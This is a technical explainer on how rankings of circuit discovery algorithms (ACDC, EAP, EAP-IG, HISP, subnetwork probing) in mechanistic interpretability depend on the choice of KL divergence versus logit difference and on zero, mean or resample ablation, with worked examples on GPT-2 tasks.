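# How rankings of circuit discovery algorithms change with KL divergence, logit difference and ablation type

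## Circuits, ablations and the two output measures

Circuit discovery is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A circuit is a small part of a network that carries out one behaviour, such as picking the right name to finish a sentence. Researchers found the first circuits in language models by hand, through long series of experiments. Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), an algorithm published in 2023, goes through a network's connections one at a time and deletes those that matter little. Other algorithms use gradients to estimate the importance of every connection at once, or learn by gradient descent which connections to keep.

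Published comparisons disagree about which of these algorithms is best, partly because researchers can delete a connection and measure the effect in different ways. They may replace the connection's signal with zero, an average, or the signal from a different prompt. They then usually measure the change in output with KL divergence, which compares the whole output, or logit difference, which compares two candidate answers. An algorithm that comes first under one combination of these choices may come second under another.

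### The model as a graph

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely that token is to come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, giving a token with logit $z_t$ the probability $e^{z_t}/\sum_s e^{z_s}$.

Between input and logits, attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at a single position. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model and the one usually studied in this literature, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP.

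All components read from and add to one running total, the residual stream. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, therefore treat the model as a graph whose nodes are the components. The input of a node $v$ is a plain sum of what earlier nodes put out:

$$\text{input}_v = \sum_{u \to v} a_u$$

An edge $u \to v$ is one term of that sum. Because the terms add, a researcher can replace $a_u$ in the input to $v$ without changing it in the input to any other node. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, contrast this with replacing a node's output, which changes the input to every downstream node and so disturbs many more pathways.

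A model has many edges because each component connects to all later layers, not only the next. Many studies also count separate edges into each attention head's three inputs (its query, key and value). *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), which introduced ACDC, counts 32,923 edges in GPT-2 small this way. A circuit is a subset of these edges, usually a few dozen to about a thousand.

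To run a circuit by itself, researchers give the model a prompt, let the circuit's edges carry the values the model computes, and overwrite the values on all other edges. The circuit's components still compute as usual, but some of their input comes from the overwritten edges, so the choice of replacement values also affects what they compute.

The experiments mostly use pairs of prompts, with a clean prompt that elicits the behaviour and a corrupted prompt that closely resembles it but has a different right answer, or none. The choice of pair determines which part of the computation the experiment can detect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" picks out the components that deal with the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian translation picks out those that deal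 with the language and may miss those that recall facts.

### Three recurring tasks

Three tasks come up in nearly every comparison, because people had already traced a circuit for each by hand.

The first task is indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The circuit they found has 26 attention heads. Their corrupted sentences keep the template but use three unrelated names (Alice and Bob go to the store, and Charlie gives the drink), so the next word should still be a name, but no particular name is correct.

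Greater-Than is also a GPT-2 small task. Hanna and colleagues used prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", after which any two-digit ending above 32 makes sense. The corrupted prompt changes the start year to 1701, which makes almost every ending valid. With so many right and wrong answers, there is no natural pair of tokens to compare. They scored the model by probability difference instead, adding up the probability of all valid endings and subtracting that of all invalid ones:

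$$\text{PD} = \sum_{y > YY} p_y - \sum_{y \le YY} p_y$$

Here $YY$ is the two-digit start year. The score runs from −1 to 1.

Docstring uses a much smaller model, with four layers of attention heads and no MLPs, trained on English and Python. The prompt is a function definition followed by the start of its documentation. In one example, the definition lists the arguments `files, obj, state, size, shape, option`. The documentation describes `state` and `size`, then breaks off after a third `:param`, where the correct continuation is `shape`. In *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (2023), Heimersheim and Janiak report that the model picks the correct argument only 56% of the time. Their corrupted prompts replace argument names with random words and keep the layout the same. They studied how the model selects among the names, and deliberately left out how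 it predicts that a name comes next.

### What stands in for a removed signal

An ablation replaces a signal to remove the information it carries. Zero ablation replaces the signal on an edge with zeros, which removes everything, including information that is the same on every prompt. Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary value because the network was never trained with it there, and later components may rely on the signal's average value as a constant offset. They also found that zero ablation gave noisy results in practice.

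Mean ablation replaces a signal with its average over many prompts. This removes whatever varies across those prompts and keeps whatever is constant. For example, if a head always outputs a name, averaging removes which name it is but keeps the fact that it is a name. The choice of prompts matters a lot. If Wang and colleagues had averaged over IOI sentences, the mean would still have contained the fact that one name appears twice, which is most of what the model needs to solve the task. They instead averaged over the three-name sentences, where no name repeats, and did so separately for each template to preserve the grammar.

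Resample ablation replaces an edge's signal with the signal from one other prompt. (The literature also calls this activation patching or interchange intervention.) Counterfactual ablation is the special case where the other prompt is the matched corrupted one. The edge keeps any information the two prompts share, but where they differ, it now carries the other prompt's information. In Greater-Than, a component that normally raises the endings above 32 will raise all endings above 01 when given the 1701 signal. The excluded parts of the model then push towards wrong answers, so getting the task right is a fairly hard test for a circuit. Hanna and colleagues' circuit kept 89.5% of the model's probability difference under these conditions.

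Conmy and colleagues adopt the usual argument for resampling, that zeros and averages put the network into states no real prompt would produce. Miller and colleagues are less inclined to call one ablation best. In their view, the ablation partly defines the task. Someone who wants the IOI circuit to include the mechanism for predicting that a name comes next should use zero ablation, because resampling and mean ablation leave that information in the network. Someone who wants only the mechanism that picks between names should use the mean. If they are right, two algorithms run under different ablations were solving slightly different problems, and there may be no fact about which found the better circuit.

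### KL divergence and logit difference

Write $P_M$ for the full model's probabilities over the next token and $P_C$ for the circuit's. The KL divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_M \,\|\, P_C) = \sum_t P_M(t)\,\log\frac{P_M(t)}{P_C(t)}$$

averaged over prompts. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so lower is better. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and weights each token by the probability the full model gives it. A circuit that neglects a token the model considers likely pays heavily.

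The logit difference involves two tokens only:

$$\text{LD} = z_{\text{correct}} - z_{\text{wrong}}$$

For IOI the wrong token is the other name in the sentence, and GPT-2 small's logit difference averages 3.56. For Docstring, Heimersheim and Janiak use whichever wrong argument name scores highest, and recalculate it each time. The usual way to score a circuit is to divide its logit difference by the full model's. A circuit that scores 100% separates the two answers as strongly as the full model does. Scores can also be negative or exceed 100%.

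The softmax formula gives $\text{LD} = \log\big(P(\text{correct})/P(\text{wrong})\big)$. Logit difference is therefore the log odds between the two answers, and changing any other token's logit does not affect it. A three-token vocabulary illustrates this, with the correct answer, the wrong answer and one other word. Circuit A exactly matches the full model's logits for the two answers but raises the other word's logit by three. In circuit B, the differences between logits are all slightly too small.

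| | Logits (correct, wrong, other) | Probabilities | Logit difference | KL from the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 3, 0, 2 | 0.705, 0.035, 0.259 | 3 | 0 |
| Circuit A | 3, 0, 5 | 0.118, 0.006, 0.876 | 3 (100%) | 1.01 |
| Circuit B | 2, 0, 1 | 0.665, 0.090, 0.245 | 2 (67%) | 0.02 |

For A, the three terms of the KL sum are 1.258, 0.063 and −0.316, which sum to 1.005. For B, they are 0.041, −0.033 and 0.015, which sum to 0.023. By logit difference, A is perfect and B has lost a third of the behaviour. By KL divergence, B is nearly indistinguishable from the model, while A is far from it because it would almost always predict the other word. Although neither measure is wrong, they rank the two circuits in opposite orders.

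The better order depends on what one wants to explain. Circuit A is what might remain if a search removed the part of GPT-2 that predicts a name and kept the part that distinguishes Mary from John. It is the better circuit for someone who only cares about the second part. Heimersheim and Nanda like logit difference because it cancels out components that raise both names equally, and they trust it most when several measures disagree.

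Conmy and colleagues instead preferred KL divergence, calling it the least flawed measure they tried. (Heimersheim is an author of both papers.) Much of their argument concerns negative components, heads that push against the correct answer, some of which Wang and colleagues found in the IOI circuit. Removing such heads raises the logit difference, so a search that maximises logit difference will tend to drop them. In the three-token example, a circuit with logits (5, 0, 2) would have a logit difference of 5, or 167% of the model's, and a KL of about 0.30. KL divergence counts the change as an error whether the logit difference rises or falls. However, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, it also picks up a lot of variation unrelated to the behaviour being studied. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Conmy and colleagues were choosing an objective for an automated search,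 which will exploit flaws in that objective, while Heimersheim and Nanda were considering a person reading the results of individual experiments.

Many studies compare KL divergence with "the task metric", which for Greater-Than is usually probability difference rather than logit difference. In the three-token example, the probability difference is 0.67 for the model, 0.11 for A and 0.58 for B, so it places B closer to the model, as KL divergence does. The two measures agree here because a probability depends on every logit through the softmax, and A's inflated third logit lowers the probabilities of both answers. A change in ranking on Greater-Than may therefore come from switching between probabilities and logits, or from scoring sets of years instead of single tokens. Of the three tasks, only IOI and Docstring allow a strict comparison of KL divergence with logit difference.

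KL divergence is also prone to rounding error. Most edges barely matter, so their scores are tiny, and standard code computes a tiny KL by cancelling much larger numbers against each other, which can even give a negative result. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, scored edges one at a time with a common circuit library and compared the results with high-precision values. They counted a score as wrong if it was negative or more than 10% off. At default precision, 19% of edge scores were wrong for IOI in GPT-2 small, 46% for Greater-Than, and 59% for IOI in the larger GPT-2 medium, but only 2.4% for Docstring. The errors were in scores below about one in a million, and the 1,000 highest-scoring edges stayed the same in all four cases. At this precision, rounding can therefore change which marginal edges pass a threshold, but it is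 unlikely to explain why one algorithm overtakes another at ordinary circuit sizes. At half precision, however, the library recovered only 38% of the true top 1,000 edges in GPT-2 medium.

### Two ways of scoring an algorithm

Once an algorithm has produced circuits, there are two common ways to grade it.

Researchers can compare the circuit an algorithm finds with a reference circuit that people either found by hand or built into the model. Each edge is either in the reference or not, so discovery becomes a classification problem. The true positive rate is the share of reference edges that the algorithm found, and the false positive rate is the share of all other edges that it included. Every algorithm has a setting that controls the size of its circuits, and varying that setting traces a curve of the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1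 for perfect recovery and 0.5 for chance.

AUC needs careful interpretation when circuit edges make up such a small share of the graph. For Greater-Than, a false positive rate of 1% lets in over 300 wrong edges, more than the 262 in Conmy and colleagues' reference circuit. The reference circuits are also not definitive. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as groups of heads, which someone had to translate into a list of edges. Conmy and colleagues arrived at 1,041, 262 and 37 edges for IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 963, 235 and 24 for the same published circuits.

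The other way is to measure faithfulness, which doesn't require the reference. Faithfulness is how well the circuit reproduces the full model's output when everything outside the circuit is ablated. It has to be considered together with circuit size, because the full model is perfectly faithful to itself. Studies therefore report faithfulness at a given number of edges or plot it against the number of edges.

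Unfortunately "faithfulness" names several quantities. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses the KL divergence at the last position of the prompt. Wang and colleagues used the gap between the average logit differences of model and circuit, which was 0.46 out of 3.56, so that their circuit reached 87% of the model's performance. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, first subtract the score $m_0$ that the model gets on the corrupted prompt:

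$$\Phi = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_0}{m_{\text{model}} - m_0}$$

The best value is 1. If the corrupted prompt gives a logit difference of 0, circuit B from the example scores 0.67, as before. If the corrupted prompt swaps the two names and gives −3, the same circuit scores 5/6, or 0.83. The score also depends on the order of averaging. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit scores substantially higher if one calculates the percentage for each prompt and then averages than if one takes the percentage of the two means.

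Overlap with a reference and faithfulness can come apart badly. Conmy and colleagues give both output measures for several Docstring circuits, all under resample ablation:

| Docstring circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Mean logit difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC on KL, low threshold | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC on logit difference | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
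| Hand-found heads, all connections | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| Reference circuit | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC on KL, high threshold | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |

The reference circuit has a negative logit difference, meaning that on average it gives a wrong argument name a higher logit than the correct one. The 34-edge ACDC circuit closely matches the reference and does just as poorly. The 258-edge circuit is far more faithful, but at least 221 of its edges lie outside the reference and would count as false positives. The edges that make a circuit more faithful could therefore lower its score for agreement with the reference.

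KL divergence and logit difference, however, rank these five circuits in the same order, so the reversal in the three-token example doesn't always happen. The circuits here differ a lot in quality, and the two measures would probably disagree more often on circuits of similar quality.

### Four choices behind every ranking

Comparing two algorithms involves four choices. The discovery objective is the quantity an algorithm uses to decide which edges to keep. The discovery ablation is the value it puts on the edges it removes. The evaluation metric scores the finished circuit, and the evaluation ablation is the value put on the excluded edges during scoring. Each stage can use either of two measures and any of three ablations, which gives 36 combinations.

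Any one of the four can change a ranking on its own. Suppose one algorithm returns circuit A and another returns circuit B. A ranks higher if the evaluation metric is logit difference but lower if it is KL, even though neither search has changed. Now suppose the evaluation metric is KL and the first algorithm used logit difference as its objective. Its lower rank is then weak evidence of how well it searches, because it was optimizing a different metric. With KL as its objective, it might have returned a circuit like B.

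The choice of ablation also affects both discovery and evaluation. During discovery, it changes which edges look important. For example, an edge that carries only word positions, which are the same in every prompt, matters under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. During evaluation, it can change the score of a circuit even when the circuit itself stays the same. The IOI circuit originally scored 87%, but when Miller and colleagues applied mean ablation to edges instead of whole nodes, its median score rose well above 100%. Scores were lower under resample ablation than under mean ablation, although the difference was not statistically significant for edges.

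Although AUC is computed by comparing lists of edges, it still depends on the output measure and the ablation type, because the reference circuit came from experiments that used them. If an algorithm searches with resample ablation and the reference reflects zero ablation, the algorithm will be penalized for omitting edges that don't matter under resample ablation. Miller and colleagues warn that overlap with a "ground truth" can mislead for this reason.

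A study can attribute a reversal to one choice only if it holds the other three fixed. Conmy and colleagues nearly do this for the two discovery choices, because they reran the same algorithms with a different objective and with a different ablation and scored all the runs against the same references. Geng and colleagues isolate the evaluation choices by changing only how they score a fixed set of circuits. Comparisons across papers are much weaker evidence. Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier circuit studies, including the originals for IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, and found that no two used the same combination of ablated component type, replacement value, token positions and three other settings.

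## How the five algorithms use an objective and an ablation

A search algorithm uses two of these four choices, the discovery objective and the discovery ablation. ACDC ablates an edge, runs the model and measures how much the objective changes. Edge attribution patching (EAP) and its integrated-gradients version (EAP-IG) estimate that change from gradients instead of ablating edges one by one. Subnetwork probing (SP) and Edge Pruning partially ablate many parts of the model and learn by gradient descent which to keep. Because ACDC measures the objective directly, switching it from logit difference to KL divergence is a one-line change, but the same switch makes plain EAP useless.

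### ACDC

ACDC starts with the whole model as its circuit $C$ and shrinks it.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store what every component outputs.
2. Sort the components from the output back to the input.
3. At each component $v$, take the incoming edges one at a time. Put the stored corrupted value on the edge $u \to v$ and run the circuit on the clean prompts.
4. Delete the edge for good if the KL divergence from the full model rises by less than a threshold $\tau$. Otherwise restore it.

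The deletion rule in step 4 is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_M \,\|\, P_{C \setminus \{u \to v\}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_M \,\|\, P_C) < \tau$$

Only this rule uses the objective. The ablation determines only the value placed on the edge, so for zero ablation, step 3 uses zeros instead of the stored values.

ACDC works backwards from the output, which helps it remove components that no longer affect the result. Once it has deleted every edge out of a component, deleting an edge into that component changes the objective by exactly zero, so ACDC deletes those edges too. Deleted edges keep their replacement values for the rest of the search. ACDC therefore tests edges near the input in a network that already carries a lot of corrupted signal, and whether it keeps an edge depends on which edges it has already deleted.

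ACDC's threshold $\tau$ limits how much each deletion can raise the KL divergence, but not the total increase. The KL divergence starts at zero, so its final value could in principle approach $\tau$ times the number of deleted edges. In one IOI run, Conmy and colleagues used $\tau = 0.00398$ and kept 443 of GPT-2 small's 32,923 edges. The bound for that run is about 129, which is too loose to be a useful guarantee. The loose bound is harmless only because most deletions barely change the KL divergence. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) instead describes ACDC as deleting an edge if the metric stays within a tolerance of its full-model value. That rule would limit the total change, so the same threshold could give a much larger circuit.

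To use another objective, Conmy and colleagues replace KL divergence with any quantity $F$ that should be low, such as the negative of the logit difference. ACDC then deletes an edge if

$$F(C \setminus \{u \to v\}) - F(C) < \tau$$

(Their appendix prints the left-hand side with the opposite sign, which would make ACDC delete the important edges.) With negative logit difference as the objective, ACDC deletes every edge that lowers the logit difference, however large its effect.

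They tried two repairs. One compares distances from the full model's logit difference:

$$|F(C \setminus \{u \to v\}) - F(M)| - |F(C) - F(M)| < \tau$$

Under this rule, the same edge can look helpful or harmful depending on whether the current circuit scores above or below the model. In an early IOI run, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, compared with the model's 3.55, and the results became inconsistent between runs. The other repair deletes an edge only if $|F(C \setminus \{u \to v\}) - F(C)| < \tau$, which keeps any edge with a large effect in either direction. This repair did worse on IOI than plain logit difference.

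A threshold also has the units of its objective. A change of 0.05 in KL divergence is not the same amount of damage as a change of 0.05 in logit difference, so a fair comparison of objectives has to vary $\tau$ for each one.

ACDC's results can also depend on the order in which it tests a component's incoming edges. By default, it goes from later layers to earlier ones and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones. On the induction task, where a small model continues a sequence it has seen earlier in the text, Conmy and colleagues got better results by going through the heads in increasing order.

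A component that needs only one of two signals shows why. Take

$$f(x, y) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. If $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1, this is an OR gate, with output 1 unless both are 0. Suppose both are 1 on the clean prompt and the ablation is zero. Removing $x$ gives $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(0) = 1$, so nothing changes and ACDC deletes that edge. Removing $y$ as well gives $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1) = 0$, so ACDC keeps the second edge. In the opposite order it would have kept $x$ and deleted $y$. When Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer around this gate, ACDC found one input and missed the other. The replacement value matters here as well. If the corrupted prompt had $x = 0$ but $y = 1$, resampling would never bring both signals to zero, and ACDC would delete both edges.

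ACDC is slow because it needs a forward pass, meaning a run of the model from input to output, for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) write in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that the number of passes grows exponentially with the number of nodes. This seems to be a slip, because the loop visits each edge once and the number of edges grows at most with the square of the number of nodes. GPT-2 small still takes up to 32,923 passes over the whole set of prompts, and a different threshold needs a new search. Conmy and colleagues report that an IOI run took eight minutes on one A100 GPU, using a coarser graph that did not split each head's inputs. Runs on the full graph that kept more than 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours.

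### EAP and HISP

EAP, which Syed and colleagues introduced, estimates the effect of ablating an edge instead of measuring it. Let $L$ be the objective, $a_u$ the output of component $u$ on the clean prompt, and $a'_u$ its output on the corrupted prompt. If $L$ were a linear function of the signal on the edge, replacing $a_u$ with $a'_u$ would change it by exactly

$$\Delta_{u \to v} = (a'_u - a_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

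where $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of $L$ with respect to the input of $v$. For a real model this is the first term of a Taylor series, and EAP drops the rest.

The formula takes little compute because all edges into the same component input share one gradient. The input of $v$ is a sum of edge signals, so a small change to any of them has the same effect on $L$ as an equal change to the sum. A single backward pass, which computes gradients from the output back to the input, supplies all of these gradients. EAP needs only that backward pass and two forward passes, one clean and one corrupted, followed by a dot product for each edge.

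It then takes the absolute value of each score, averages over the prompts, sorts the edges and keeps the top $k$. One set of scores gives a circuit of every size, and each circuit contains all the smaller ones.

Because EAP takes the absolute values of its scores, it treats negative components differently from ACDC. A head that strongly opposes the correct answer gets a high absolute score, so EAP tends to keep it even when the objective is logit difference, whereas ACDC with the same objective deletes it. The two algorithms can therefore select for different kinds of circuit even when they use the same metric and ablation.

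The replacement value enters EAP only through the difference $a'_u - a_u$. With zero ablation this difference is $-a_u$, and with mean ablation it is the average activation minus $a_u$. The gradient doesn't depend on the ablation type, because EAP always computes it in the clean, unablated model. EAP's estimate is linear, so it usually becomes less accurate as the difference grows. Even with corrupted prompts, Syed and colleagues found an $R^2$ of only 0.27 on Docstring between EAP scores and the measured effects of the same ablations.

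EAP also scores every edge with all the others intact, so it cannot detect when either of two edges would suffice without the other. In the OR gate, the input to the ReLU is $1 - x - y$, which equals −1 when both signals are 1. The ReLU is flat there, so the gradient for each signal is zero and EAP misses both edges.

Head importance score for pruning (HISP) is an older relative of EAP that scores whole components. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, wanted to know how many attention heads they could remove from trained language models without hurting performance. They multiplied each head's output $a_h$ by a variable $\xi_h$, which is 1 normally and 0 for a removed head, and scored the head by how sensitive the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ is to that variable:

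$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}\left|a_h^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_h}\right|$$

Moving $\xi_h$ from 1 to 0 shrinks the head's output to nothing, so this version assumes zero ablation. Conmy and colleagues generalised it by letting $\xi$ move a component's output from its clean value to its corrupted one. They also replaced the training loss with a chosen objective $F$ and applied the score to MLPs and to each head's query, key and value. For a component $c$, and averaging over $n$ prompts, the score becomes

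$$I_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\big(a_c(x_i) - a_c(x'_i)\big)^\top \frac{\partial F(x_i)}{\partial a_c(x_i)}\right|$$

Apart from the absolute value, this is attribution patching applied to components, whereas EAP applies it to edges. Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial because, without it, large positive and negative effects on different prompts cancel out.

HISP differs from EAP in two practical ways. It divides the scores in each layer by their $\ell_2$ norm, so a component's rank depends partly on how it compares with others in its layer. It also selects the top $k$ components and includes every edge between them, so it can't keep a head's useful connections to other selected components while dropping the useless ones.

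### Why plain EAP cannot use KL divergence

Conmy and colleagues recommended KL divergence for ACDC, but EAP gives every edge a score of zero under it. To see why, write $P_C$ for the output distribution of the network while a signal inside it varies, and $z_t$ for its logit for token $t$. The full model's distribution $P_M$ stays fixed. Only the $-\sum_t P_M(t) \log P_C(t)$ part of the KL divergence depends on the logits, and differentiating it through the softmax gives

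$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_M \,\|\, P_C)}{\partial z_t} = P_C(t) - P_M(t)$$

EAP takes its gradient before anything is ablated, so $P_C = P_M$ and the right-hand side is zero for every token. By the chain rule, the gradient for any signal earlier in the model is a weighted sum of these zeros, so it is also zero. The EAP score is therefore zero however large $a'_u - a_u$ is, and whether it comes from zero, mean or resample ablation.

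Syed and colleagues make this argument geometrically. KL divergence is at its lowest possible value for the unablated model, so its slope there is zero in every direction. Moving away from that point raises the KL divergence, but the increase first appears in the second-order term of the Taylor series, which EAP leaves out.

Logit difference does not have this problem. Its gradient is 1 for the correct answer's logit, −1 for the wrong answer's and 0 for the rest, wherever one takes it. The probability difference that Greater-Than uses has the gradient

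$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{PD}}{\partial z_t} = P(t)\,(s_t - \mathrm{PD})$$

where $s_t$ is 1 for a valid year, −1 for an invalid one and 0 for any other token. This is usually nonzero, although it shrinks as the model becomes certain of a valid answer and PD approaches 1.

The three-token example shows that EAP can miss an edge's entire effect on KL divergence. The full model's logits are 3 for the correct answer, 0 for the wrong one and 2 for the other word. Suppose that ablating an edge lowers the correct answer's logit from 3 to 2. The logit difference falls by 1, exactly as EAP predicts. The KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.115, but EAP predicts no change.

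ACDC can use KL divergence because it compares the objective's values before and after a real ablation, so it doesn't need gradients. Anyone comparing ACDC with plain EAP must therefore either give the two algorithms different objectives or run ACDC with one that its designers advise against. Syed and colleagues ran ACDC with both objectives.

HISP should fail as EAP does, because it also takes its gradient in the clean model. But Conmy and colleagues report HISP results for KL divergence, and the formula above does not explain how they got them. Perhaps their code took the gradient at a different point. If not, the scores were rounding errors, which the division within each layer would have scaled up to an ordinary size. Either way, HISP's results under KL divergence are weak evidence about the method.

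### EAP-IG

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, fix the problem by taking the gradient at several points instead of one. They borrow from integrated gradients, a method for finding which parts of an input drive a model's output. Let $x$ and $x'$ be the clean and corrupted prompts as embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens at the model's input. Embeddings can be mixed, unlike words, so one can feed the model a blend of the two prompts. EAP-IG does this at $m$ evenly spaced points and averages the gradients:

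$$\Delta^{\mathrm{IG}}_{u \to v} = (a'_u - a_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

At $k = m$ the input is the clean prompt, so EAP-IG with $m = 1$ is the same as EAP. At every earlier point the input is partly corrupted, so the model's output generally differs from its clean output. When it does, the KL divergence is above zero and its gradient is usually nonzero.

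In the three-token example, suppose the correct answer's logit moves in a straight line from 2 on the corrupted prompt to 3 on the clean one. With $m = 5$, the gradients of the KL divergence at the five points are −0.187, −0.138, −0.089, −0.043 and 0, which average −0.091. Multiplying this average by the change in the logit from clean to corrupted, −1, gives an estimate of 0.091. The true rise is 0.115, and the EAP estimate is 0. Under KL divergence the gradient at the last point is always zero, so only the other four points contribute to the estimate.

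The OR gate's inputs also get better scores. If both signals move together from 0 to 1, the five points are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The gate's output changes with its inputs at the first two points and is flat at the other three, so each input gets an absolute score of 0.4. EAP gives both inputs a score of 0, and ACDC finds only one of them.

These examples make EAP-IG look somewhat more accurate than it is, because only the signals of interest change. In a real model, blending the prompts changes every component's output at once. The average gradient for one edge therefore comes from a network that is partly corrupted everywhere, and the edge's score may not match the effect of ablating that edge alone. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's scores correlated with those effects better than EAP's did, but did not consistently estimate them with less error.

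EAP-IG therefore uses the corrupted prompt in both the difference $a'_u - a_u$ and the gradients, which makes it less obvious how to use other ablations. For zero or mean ablation, the difference is easy to change, but there is no matching prompt to blend with the clean one. A researcher can keep blending the clean and corrupted embeddings, so that the gradients still depend on the corrupted prompt, or blend activations inside the model instead. Hanna and colleagues describe a version by Samuel Marks and colleagues that blends activations. It worked about as well as Hanna and colleagues' own version, but it is slower because it needs a separate set of runs for each successive layer.

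Integrated gradients normally takes 20 to 300 steps, but Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's results changed little beyond three, and used five. They suggest that EAP-IG needs fewer steps because clean and corrupted prompts are much closer together than, for example, a photograph and the black image usually used as its baseline. A simpler method averages just the gradients at the clean and corrupted ends, and EAP-IG beat it on only one of six tasks. With KL divergence, the gradient at the clean end is zero, so the average is half the gradient at the corrupted end. In the three-token example, this gives 0.119, which is closer to the true 0.115 than EAP-IG's estimate.

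They also changed how they build a circuit from the scores. Taking the top $k$ edges can leave a component with outgoing edges but no incoming ones, or the reverse. Their greedy search starts at the output and repeatedly adds the edge with the highest absolute score among those leading into a component already in the circuit, so every component it adds has a path to the output. The researchers then remove any components that still lack incoming edges.

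That last step can change the circuit's output under zero ablation, but not under counterfactual ablation. Under counterfactual ablation, a component with no incoming circuit edges receives only corrupted signals, so it outputs exactly what it would on the corrupted prompt. Its outgoing edges already carry their replacement values, so removing them has no effect. Under zero ablation, a component that receives only zeros may still output a nonzero value, for example because it adds a constant, and removing its edges replaces that value with zero. Edge counts taken after this clean-up are therefore comparable between studies only if the studies use the same ablation.

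Seth and colleagues recommend EAP-IG as the default in their toolkit, which also offers ACDC and EAP. Readers still need to check which objective a study used with EAP-IG. Hanna and colleagues ran it with both the task metric and KL divergence, and treated the two versions as separate methods.

### Subnetwork probing

SP began as a way to find out what a language model has learned about grammar. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) looked for a part of the language model BERT that could do a task such as labelling parts of speech. They left the model's weights unchanged and learned a mask over them while training a small classifier to read the answers from the model's output. A mask value of 1 keeps a weight, and 0 sets it to zero.

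Gradient descent can't adjust a mask that jumps between 0 and 1, so they used a random mask that can also take values in between. For each mask value $Z_i$ they draw a random number $u_i$, uniformly from 0 to 1, and combine it with a learnable parameter $\theta_i$:

$$S_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta_i + \ln u_i - \ln(1 - u_i)}{\beta}\right)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the values cluster near the two ends. The mask value $Z_i$ is $1.2\,S_i - 0.1$, clipped between 0 and 1, and its distribution is called a hard concrete distribution. The mask is exactly 0 if $S_i$ is below 1/12 and exactly 1 if $S_i$ is above 11/12. Between these thresholds, the mask changes with $S_i$, which gives gradient descent a slope to follow. Raising $\theta_i$ makes the weight more likely to be kept.

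The training loss is the task loss plus $\lambda R$. The penalty $R$ is the average probability that a mask value is above zero, which has a simple formula:

$$R = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \sigma\!\left(\theta_i - \beta \log\frac{0.1}{1.1}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of mask values. A larger $\lambda$ gives a smaller subnetwork.

Conmy and colleagues made three changes so that SP would do the same job as ACDC. They dropped the classifier. They replaced the original loss, which compared predictions with correct labels, with the KL divergence between the masked model and the full one, or with the task metric where they wanted to test that. Finally, they put the mask on components' outputs instead of on weights, and used it to blend clean and corrupted values:

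$$\tilde{a}_c = Z_c\, a_c + (1 - Z_c)\, a'_c$$

Setting $a'_c$ to zero gives zero ablation. After training, each mask value is rounded to 0 or 1. As in HISP, the circuit then contains every edge between two surviving components.

SP can use KL divergence even though it relies on gradients. If every mask value were 1, the masked model would match the full model and the gradient of the KL divergence would be zero, as it is for EAP. But random sampling puts some mask values below 1 and the sparsity penalty pushes them lower, so training soon moves away from the point where the gradient is zero.

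The ablation affects SP throughout training. A partly open mask sends forward a blend of the clean and ablated signals, and later components compute their outputs from it. With zero ablation the blend is a weaker version of the clean signal, while with corrupted prompts it might contain half of "Mary" and half of "Alice". The final circuit has no such blends because each component is either in or out. The objective during training therefore measures something slightly different from the circuit that SP returns, and the difference can grow if many mask values are still near the middle of their range when training stops.

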